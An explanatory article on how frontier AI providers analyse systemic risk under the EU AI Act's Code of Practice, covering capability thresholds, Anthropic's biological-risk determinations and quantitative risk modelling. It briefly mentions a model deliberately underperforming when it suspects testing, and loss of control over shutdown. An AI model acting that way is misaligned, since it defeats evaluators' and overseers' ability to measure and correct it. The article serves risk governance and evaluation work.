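# Systemic-risk analysis for frontier AI models: evidence, estimates, independent evaluation and monitoring

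## What systemic risk means and how it is analysed

Systemic-risk analysis means judging how likely a powerful general-purpose AI model is to contribute to large-scale harm, and how bad that harm would be. The companies that build these models do most of this analysis, both before and after release. In the European Union they have been legally required to do it since August 2025, when the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, began to apply. The Act states the duty briefly, and the details are set out in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (hereafter "the Code") is the most detailed public description of how to analyse systemic risk.

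### The legal definitions

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's official online text, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different products. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. The definition excludes models that are used only for research or prototyping and are not yet on the market. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name.

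The same article defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. By this definition, "This model can explain how to break into a power grid" is not yet a statement of risk, because it gives neither a probability nor a severity. Much of the argument over method is about how far evidence of what a model can do supports estimates of how much harm to expect.

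Article 3(65) defines systemic risk more narrowly. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that "match or exceed" those shown by the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms build on it. Because the definition depends on the most advanced models, it shifts as they improve, and a model at the frontier this year may be well behind it next year even if no one has altered it.

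A moving definition is hard to administer, and the Act supplements it with a fixed threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

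The experts who drafted the Code doubted that the 10^25 threshold would stay suitable for long. The chairs wrote in a statement at the head of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code, that they had assumed the rules would cover only 5 to 15 providers, and that by some estimates hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. The Commission can change the threshold, but it was still 10^25 as of 27 July 2026, after a round of amendments to the Act.

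This usage differs from the one in finance, where "systemic" refers to the breakdown of a whole system, as when local bank failures in the 1930s set off others, and analysts study the connections between institutions more than any single institution. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that the AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of single, very advanced models. They argue that discrimination or false output on a large scale can destabilise institutions even when the model responsible is far from the frontier, and that several models built on similar data can fail together. This is a fair objection to the word, and perhaps to the scope of the law. It matters less for method, because analysts of a frontier model still have to judge how likely it is to contribute to a given harm.

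The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses the term in yet another way, for effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. It classes cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and manipulation as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. None of the four risks that the Code singles out is therefore systemic in the *Report*'s sense, although Yoshua Bengio chaired both the *Report* and one of the working groups behind the Code.

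### Four risks and three sources of risk

Providers that sign the Code commit to looking for systemic risks of every kind, but they must always analyse four, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues list in an appendix to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is the risk that a model helps to cause an attack or accident with such materials, for instance by helping people obtain or make materials that they otherwise could not. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Cyber offence covers large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure. Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at a large population or a few people who make high-stakes decisions.

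For each of these, the analyst looks for sources of risk, most of which the Code sorts into capabilities, propensities and affordances. A capability is something a model can do, such as find an unknown flaw in software. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as deceive its user about whether it has finished a task. An affordance is something its circumstances allow. For example, a model with a command line and an internet connection can act on a software flaw that the same model could only describe if confined to a chat window. Each calls for its own kind of evidence. Testers who push a model hard learn what it can do, but little about what it tends to do without that pressure. Affordances depend largely on product decisions, which a provider can change overnight without retraining the model.

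### From identification to mitigation

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories; xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Each has agreed to carry out a full assessment before placing a model on the market and again whenever something undermines the case for the model's safety, such as a serious incident or a large gain in capability. Between full assessments, each company runs lighter tests at trigger points it has chosen in advance.

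A full assessment begins with identification, in which the provider lists risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, keeps those that meet the legal tests for a systemic risk, and adds the four specified ones. For each risk, it then writes risk scenarios, which describe paths by which the model could lead to the harm. The measure on scenarios is one sentence long and requires only that their number and level of detail be "appropriate". This is little guidance for an important step, because nobody will set out to test a path that hasn't been written down.

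The provider then analyses the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. It compares its findings with criteria it fixed in advance, chiefly risk tiers (levels, usually of capability, whose crossing requires stronger safeguards), and allows a safety margin. The provider sets these tiers itself, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that because it must set them early, it cannot relax them when a release date is near. If the risk is acceptable, the provider may proceed. If not, it must mitigate the risk. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, limit access to vetted users, protect the model's parameters against theft, or keep the model off the market. It then repeats the assessment, starting with identification.

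The results go into a Model Report for the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models. According to the Commission, the Office can enforce the rules with fines from 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after that date, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

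### The five parts of analysis, followed through one case

The Code divides the analysis of each risk into five parts, Measures 3.1 to 3.5. A hypothetical case shows how they fit together. A provider is about to release a model that writes good code. In one of the provider's cyber scenarios, a moderately skilled criminal group uses the model to find a flaw in a hospital chain's remote-access software, writes a program to exploit the flaw, enters the network, spreads from machine to machine, and encrypts the patient records for ransom.

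Measure 3.1 calls for model-independent information, meaning evidence not tied to one model. The Code suggests sources such as literature reviews, market analyses, incident databases, forecasts, and interviews or panels with experts. In the hospital case, incident records give a rough idea of how often such attacks happen and what they cost. A market analysis shows what the same group can already get from rival models and ordinary hacking tools, which matters because only the difference the new model makes should be attributed to it. The provider might also run an expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from specialists. Suppose the specialists say that groups of this kind can usually buy access to a network but get stuck when they try to spread through it.

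The provider uses that answer to decide what to test. Measure 3.2 covers model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or causes when people use it. The Code expressly requires providers to use the information from Measure 3.1 when designing them. The testers here might build a replica of a hospital network and have the model try to move through it. They might run an uplift study, which measures how much the model increases people's success rate by comparing participants who have the model with others who have only the usual tools. Red-teamers, who act as adversaries, would try to prompt the model into complying with requests it normally refuses.

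The testers must also practise model elicitation, the technical work of drawing out the most a model can do, at least as well as the criminals in the scenario could. Otherwise a low score may reflect only weak testing. They must also account for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, because a model that notices may underperform on purpose. Finally, some of the testing has to be open-ended. In the hospital case, it might reveal that the model can write convincing emails to ward staff, a way into the network that the scenario had left out.

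In risk modelling, under Measure 3.3, the provider breaks the scenario into the steps that connect the model to the harm and matches the evidence to each step. The incident records go with entry to the network, the replica test with the spread through it, and so on to the ransom. This shows where the model makes a difference, where it makes none, and where evidence is missing. If nobody has tested whether the model helps the group stay hidden for the days the attack would take, for example, the provider returns to Measure 3.2 for another test. CSET describes the same feedback from modelling to the design of evaluations, and the Code notes that the five parts "may overlap and may need to be implemented recursively".

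From the risk model the provider derives a risk estimate under Measure 3.4, a statement of the probability and the severity of the harm. The Code allows several forms:

- a risk score, which can be one word, such as "moderate";
- a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, which would place the hospital attack at "unlikely" and "high", or, with (invented) numbers, at 1–5% a year and 50–200 million euros of damage;
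- a probability distribution, which gives the chance of every size of loss, including the small chance of a very large one;
- any other adequate format, in numbers, in words or in a mixture of the two.

Some of these forms give much more information than others, and matrices can even rank risks in the wrong order. The Code still allows providers to use any of them to meet the same requirement. Whichever form the provider picks, the estimate feeds into the decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

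Under Measure 3.5, post-market monitoring, the provider checks its risk estimate against what happens after release. It collects reports from users, pays outsiders who find faults, monitors public forums and known malware, and records breaches of its terms of use. It must also give free access to independent external evaluators, who have no financial, operational or management dependence on it. These evaluators receive the most capable version on the market, its reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) and, where one exists, a helpful-only version with few or no safety refusals.

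If, six months later, an analyst finds code in a ransomware sample that clearly came from the model and does something the model failed to do in the replica network, the elicitation under Measure 3.2 was too weak. The provider has to repeat the test, change the corresponding step in the risk model, raise the estimate, and consider whether the risk is still acceptable. The attack also joins the incident records that the provider consults under Measure 3.1 when it assesses its next model. The work is therefore a cycle, despite the sequential numbering from 3.1 to 3.5, and an error at any point carries into the following steps until somebody notices it.

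### What the Code leaves open

The Code requires providers to use methods that are at least "state of the art" for evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation. Its glossary defines this as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever providers accept at a given time as the best way to assess and mitigate these risks. The Code therefore requires providers to go beyond the methods they accept as best, but it doesn't name any modelling or estimation method that would qualify. A company could claim to have complied whether it only described a risk as "moderate" or fitted a probability distribution to thousands of simulated attacks.

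The drafters left the choice of methods open because, as they acknowledge in the Code's recitals, determining the most effective ones is still an evolving challenge. A list of techniques approved in July 2025 would have become outdated. The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years. Formal technical standards could narrow the choice, but according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The briefing also notes that only such standards carry a legal presumption of conformity, a benefit that CSET had attributed to the Code.

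The research organisation GovAI found in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

Two American state laws also let companies choose how to assess risk, but require them to disclose their method. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, to publish summaries of their assessments when they release a model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

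There are three competing views on how to analyse systemic risk. Many developers hold that a provider should set capability thresholds in advance, test whether a model has crossed them, and leave the rest to expert judgement, because the data needed to estimate probabilities reliably do not exist. Others argue that risk is by definition a matter of probability and severity, so the provider should estimate both, however roughly, and show how it did so. A third group distrusts any company's assessment of its own product, whatever the method, and would rely mainly on independent evaluators with enough access to check it.

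## The case for deciding by capability thresholds and expert judgement

Most frontier companies decide whether to release a model by assessing what it can do. They add safeguards if it has reached a capability threshold, or if they cannot tell whether it has.

### Why start from capability?

The main reason to decide by capability thresholds and expert judgement is that a company can find out whether a model helps people design a virus before anybody has tried to misuse it. It cannot observe how often attackers succeed with the model's help until the attacks have begun. Older high-risk industries became safer by learning from their accidents, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that this may not work for AI, because some of the possible harms are irreversible or global.

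Nobody has a record of AI-assisted biological catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Suppose that specialists put the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack with a new model's help somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 (the numbers are invented). The lower figure might justify release but the higher one would not, so the estimate would not settle the decision. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) generally favour numerical estimates but accept that for some risks the error bars are unacceptably large. They also note that capability tests are relatively simple to carry out.

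Simplicity matters because the decisions come quickly. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released three models in ten weeks: Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Each needed its own verdict on biological weapons, so a method that took a year for each model would be too slow.

A company can also apply a threshold with weaker evidence than it would need to estimate a probability. It only has to decide whether to treat the model as having crossed the threshold, and when in doubt it can choose the stricter option.

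### From a tier to a safeguard

The provider begins by defining risk tiers, which Measure 4.1 of the Code requires for each of the four specified risks. It must define the tiers in terms of capabilities, but may add propensities, risk estimates or other metrics. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

Anthropic has two tiers for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists.

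OpenAI draws a similar distinction in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. A model is High in this domain if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering and synthesis process without human involvement. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has a critical capability level for a model that helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is a judgement about risk, so that level does not depend on capability alone. Because the companies assume different users and make different comparisons, one could place a model above its threshold while another placed the same model below.

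Next the company chooses tests that could rule a tier out or in. Ruling a tier out is easier, because a model that fails a fair test of a skill needed to cause the harm is below the tier. Passing proves much less, since a model can answer exam questions about viruses and still be of little use to somebody trying to grow one. As models improve, they pass the simpler tests, and the company needs longer and more realistic exercises with people, which are slower to run and harder to score. How well any of these tests predict real use is a separate problem.

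The company then adds a safety margin. The Code requires the margin to allow for gains in capability after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. In practice, a company can set a test's cutoff below the capability level that worries it, treat an unclear result as crossing the threshold, or apply the safeguards for a higher tier than the model has reached.

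The burden of safety margins falls mostly on legitimate users. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology requests by about 85% in August 2026 because too many were false alarms. The model continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

Somebody has to weigh the evidence and decide. Under the policies Stelling and colleagues examined, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer receive a capabilities report and a safeguards report, and they share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The leaders can also decide without the group's recommendation, and the board can reverse their decisions.

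Finally, the tier determines the safeguards. For CB-1, Anthropic uses classifiers (programs that block dangerous exchanges in real time), controls on who may be exempt from them, rewards for people who report ways around them, and protection against theft of the model's parameters.

The Code says a provider may do without independent external evaluators for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published or have been found to pose acceptable risk in a full assessment, and the provider must know it well. The new model qualifies if the provider foresees no materially different risk scenario, if it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and if no known difference between the two models is likely to raise the risk.

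Anthropic uses similar reasoning outside the exemption. When releasing Claude Sonnet 5, it judged that the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. Comparing models this way saves effort for the models that need it, but the result is only as sound as the judgement about the model used for comparison.

### One decision: Claude Mythos 5.1 and biological weapons

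Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives an example of this method. The two names refer to the same model. Fable is for the general public and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser ones.

For CB-1, Anthropic ran three automated evaluations. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks that involve planning how to acquire a pathogen from beginning to end, above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions that include images, where human experts averaged 0.221. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that would evade screening by companies that make DNA to order, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that this test shows whether a design would work biologically, and intends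 to retire it.

The company concluded from these results and the wider evidence that the model's capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold". It found the question hard to settle with full confidence, and treated the model as having crossed. The margin worked here as its defenders say it should, because the company could act without first resolving the doubt.

CB-2 was harder to assess. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with a largely unrestricted version of the model. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight of the kind a world-leading expert could give). The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet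 given any of Anthropic's models a 4, the score closest to the definition of CB-2.

Another exercise gave more cause for concern. Each team paired a PhD-level biologist with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. The firm that ran the exercise concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

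The company weighed this against the model's errors. Reviewers found tenfold mistakes in scaling up, doses and yields that turned out to be guesses, and optimistic plans that the model revised only when challenged. It also kept returning to the same design, however it was prompted. Users who knew the field caught these errors, while others carried them forward. This is evidence against the model having reached CB-2, because it cannot replace an expert if a team still needs one to check its work.

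Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold". It still restricted dual-use biology research in the public version, keeping the expanded safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5.

The verdict seems reasonable, since the crop exercise compared generalists with ordinary specialists and CB-2 concerns world-leading ones. But it was a judgement rather than a measurement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, found that most of the case rests on the model's failures of strategy, ideas and calibration in exercises with people. Another panel might have weighed those failures differently.

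Anthropic's later verdicts also depend partly on its earlier ones. It called its CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of that model's card. Biologists who had tested both models then rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to Mythos 5 or lower. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses the company considered disqualifying. Each comparison is fair, but the doubt about the Mythos 5 decision carries over to the decisions that followed.

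In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of another team exercise. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, although no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these cards closely, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. That is a good question, because outsiders can't tell from the ratings how close the model came to crossing CB-2, whereas the CB-1 tests have published marks.

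*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the tiers and adding warning levels between them, tied to the bottlenecks a model removes. It cites Anthropic's decision to give Mythos 5 extra protections for a tier the model had not reached. Warning levels would turn this cautious practice into a rule that others could check.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

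A company's published safety framework sets out what it has promised to do next time, which a single careful decision can't show. Stelling and colleagues, at the organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance, with each area weighted equally. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% on one it meets in part, and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider".

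Overall scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept, and none published probability or severity scores for its risk models. The companies did better on describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a release, with nine of the twelve scoring at least 50%.

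The authors caution that such low scores "may be natural" in a field this young, and call their criteria aspirational. The scores also measure written commitments, so a company can score well while ignoring its commitments, or badly because it hasn't written down its good practices. The Anthropic policy they scored dates from May 2025, and the company replaced it in February 2026. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

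Newness alone can't explain the low scores, however. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% according to the paper's abstract, or 51% according to its results. Either figure is nearly three times the median score, and each practice is one that some competitor has already put in writing.

### Capability is not the size of the risk

Two models with equal scores on every virology test differ in expected harm if one provider uses classifiers to block dangerous requests and the other lets anyone download the parameters. Caputo and colleagues therefore want to base tiers on expected harm, estimated by modelling who might use the system, what they could already do and what defences they would meet. They add that capability tests can miss a dangerous skill in a model with uneven abilities, and show only the minimum a model can do.

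A defender of thresholds can answer that the tiers already contain much of this. CB-1 specifies a kind of user and a scale of damage, not just a score in biology. The number of people who want to commit mass murder is much the same whichever model a company releases, and governments know more about it than the company does. Caputo and colleagues accept part of this argument. They would use numbers where they can, scenarios where they can't, and capability tiers where scenarios fail too.

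This approach works well for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, but less well for deciding whether the safeguards are enough. Anthropic believes that its CB-1 protections make catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". That is a risk estimate, which no capability test can produce. Anthropic gives it only in words and does not show how much risk it would accept.

A capability test also cannot reveal that a safeguard is missing. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A model can be assigned to the right tier, with the right safeguards specified, while much of its use bypasses them.

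### How much is left to the provider

In its October 2026 report on biological risk, GovAI objects that current rules leave providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and document such risks and report them to the AI Office. Evaluations have mostly concerned ordinary public release and paid less attention to trusted-access programmes, in which vetted users get a model with fewer restrictions. Regulators also see little of how providers escalate worrying findings and respond to them. GovAI recommends, among other things, that providers name a response to each capability threshold and report uplift in a standard format.

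Anthropic's documents show how much discretion a developer has. On a test of running covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated targets instead of people. These reasons are sensible, but the company gave them after seeing the score.

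Companies can also change the tiers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. In the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, the company described its change to CB-2 as a clarification and said it believed its earlier arguments for placing models below the threshold would still hold. That may well be right, but a threshold fixed in advance restrains a company only as long as the company keeps the definition unchanged. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's policy has also put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds since February 2026 and more on an overall view of risk.

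People can still disagree about whether a model has crossed a numerical threshold. Anthropic gave two reasons for finding that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, one of which was that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluation organisation METR estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, shortly before the Mythos 5.2 card appeared. Mowshowitz disagreed with the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 was still below the threshold. If the safety margin worked here as it did for CB-1, an estimate this close to the threshold would count as crossing it.

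The argument for discretion is that fixed rules go out of date. If a regulator had written the DNA-screening test into law, companies would now have to rely on a result that Anthropic thinks means little. Companies also use their discretion to be stricter than their tiers require, as Anthropic did for CB-2. Anthropic publishes its reasoning, so outsiders such as Mowshowitz can dispute it in detail. Stelling and colleagues, who marked companies down for vague commitments, accept that some vagueness may be pragmatic while the technical questions are unsettled.

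The science of testing changes from month to month, which justifies letting companies choose their tests but is a much weaker reason to leave open what happens when a model reaches a tier. A company can say now which safeguards it will apply, who can delay a release and who can overrule that decision, without knowing what next year's tests will look like. GovAI's proposal to name a response for each threshold would therefore remove very little flexibility that companies need. Without named responses, a company that was strict with one model could be lenient with the next.

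## The case for calculating risk as probability and harm

Anthropic calls the remaining risk from known biological weapons "low", but nobody can check that rating against a limit. Advocates of quantitative risk modelling want providers to estimate how often a harm will happen and how much damage it will do, show the calculation, and compare the result with a level of risk set in advance.

### What numbers make possible

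*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites aviation as a precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours. No manufacturer can test for that long, since one aircraft would have to fly for 114,155 years. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often the failures will coincide. As an invented example, suppose that an aircraft can land with either of two hydraulic systems, that each fails once in 100,000 hours, and that the failures are unrelated. Both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, so the design meets the requirement. The regulator can check the failure rates and the arithmetic instead of relying on the engineers' opinion that the aircraft is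 safe.

Numerical forecasts are also easier to test and correct. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cyberattacks fits almost any outcome. Murray and colleagues argue that if a forecast puts the increase at ten times and yearly losses stay flat, the forecasters have to find the mistake. They can then correct one number and recalculate without restarting the whole assessment. Numbers also make disagreements easier to settle. Two experts may both call a risk "moderate" while disagreeing about important parts of it. If they give 10% and 60% for the same step of an attack, they can see where they disagree.

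A few companies have put numbers into their thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, reports that the developer Magic sets one of its cyber thresholds at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested rating a model high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key cyber tasks, but the company later dropped the figure for unknown reasons. Most of the thresholds the paper reviews are yes-or-no cutoffs that depend on words such as "meaningful" and "material".

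A risk calculation can be useful even when people dispute its result. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large attempt to calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex machine. Critics disputed its probabilities, but it found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. In 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve that the operators misread.

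### Fault trees and event trees

The reactor study relied on two kinds of diagram that risk analysts still use. One, the fault tree, starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes. For the ransomware attack on a hospital chain, the analyst would write "patient records encrypted" at the top and ask what must happen first. The attackers must get into the network, spread through it and run their program. To get in, they can use a stolen password or a flaw in the remote-access software.

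The analyst multiplies probabilities at each "and". At an "or", the analyst finds the chance that every route fails and subtracts it from 1. If the password works 30% of the time and the flaw 20%, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), which is 44%.

An event tree works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. It starts with one event, such as a nurse opening a malicious attachment, and branches wherever a defence may hold or fail. Each branch ends in an outcome with its own probability and level of harm. Analysts can use a fault tree to find out what a harm requires, and an event tree to find out how far an incident might go.

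### Six steps from a scenario to a yearly loss

Murray and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, adapt these tools to AI in six steps. The first is to choose scenarios. In cyber offence, their lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations, far too many to study. They keep the realistic ones that have been common in the past and where AI could plausibly make a difference, and add a few novel ones for variety.

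In the second step they break each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate. For deliberate misuse the formula is:

expected yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor per year × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × damage per successful attack

Here p₁ to pₙ are the chances of succeeding at each step of the attack, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The analyst has to decide how finely to divide the attack. Narrow steps are easier to match with a particular test, but each division leaves out routes that an expert judging the attack as a whole would have considered.

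Third, the team estimates every quantity for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. They use crime statistics, incident reports and case studies, and a specialist reviews the estimates. To test this review, they gave one specialist twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but they tested only one person.

The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators, measurements of an AI model that give evidence about the quantities in the formula. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They accept that uplift studies and red-teaming give fuller evidence, but these methods cost more and their results apply only to the model tested.

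In the fifth step, experts connect the indicators to the formula. For example, they estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to a model is to succeed at a particular step in the scenario, given the hardest task the model can solve. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve that links test results to probabilities. A single scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. Once the curve exists, the provider can use it to estimate the probability for each new model from its benchmark results. This partly answers the complaint that calculation takes too long for companies that release a model every few weeks, but only until models can solve the hardest task on the list.

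The sixth step combines the estimates. All numbers in the following example are invented. Criminal groups attack medium-sized companies in three stages: they break in, spread through the network, and encrypt the data before anyone stops them.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 4 | 5 |
| Chance of breaking in | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of then spreading | 0.4 | 0.5 |
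| Chance of then encrypting the data | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Successful attacks per year | 16 | 36 |
| Damage per successful attack | EUR 0.5m | EUR 0.5m |
| Expected damage per year | EUR 8m | EUR 18m |

Without AI, the groups make 400 attempts a year, of which 4% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) succeed. At EUR 0.5m each, the 16 successes cost EUR 8m. With AI, they make 600 attempts, 6% succeed, and the cost is EUR 18m. The model therefore adds EUR 10m a year in damage, making the total 2.25 times as high. The number of attempts and the success rate each rise by 50%, so they contribute equally to the increase (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25).

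The last step, encrypting the data, stops four out of five of the attackers who reach it, and AI has not helped them with it. If a later model made breaking in a certainty, the damage would rise from EUR 18m to EUR 30m, but if it made encryption a certainty, the damage would rise to EUR 90m. A provider with money for one more evaluation should therefore test whether its model helps with encryption. It could easily choose a benchmark of breaking into systems instead, because that would show impressive progress.

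The formula also helps to assess whether safeguards are enough, a question that capability thresholds leave open. Suppose that the provider's safeguards stop 70% of these groups from using the model's dangerous capabilities. The expected damage is then 0.3 × 18 + 0.7 × 8, or EUR 11m, so the model adds EUR 3m a year instead of EUR 10m. People must still judge whether EUR 3m is acceptable, but they can do so with an estimate of the added damage.

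### From single values to distributions

A figure of EUR 18m looks much more certain than the guesses behind it. Murray and colleagues therefore ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them, then fit a probability distribution to the answers.

This changes the result as well as its precision. For quantities such as money, they use a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the damage from one attack is most likely EUR 0.5m but could range from EUR 0.2m to EUR 2m, the mean is EUR 0.7m. The 36 successful attacks then cost about EUR 25m a year, compared with EUR 18m if each is assumed to cause the most likely damage.

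When every quantity has a distribution, the analyst cannot simply multiply six numbers, but can use Monte Carlo simulation instead. A computer picks one value at random from each distribution, multiplies them, stores the result, and repeats this thousands of times. One draw might combine 90 actors, 7 attempts, probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.3, and damage of EUR 0.8m, which comes to about EUR 37m. Another might combine 110 actors, 3 attempts, probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and damage of EUR 0.4m, which comes to about EUR 3m. If 1,500 of 10,000 draws exceed EUR 40m, the provider can report a 15% chance that the expected damage is above that level.

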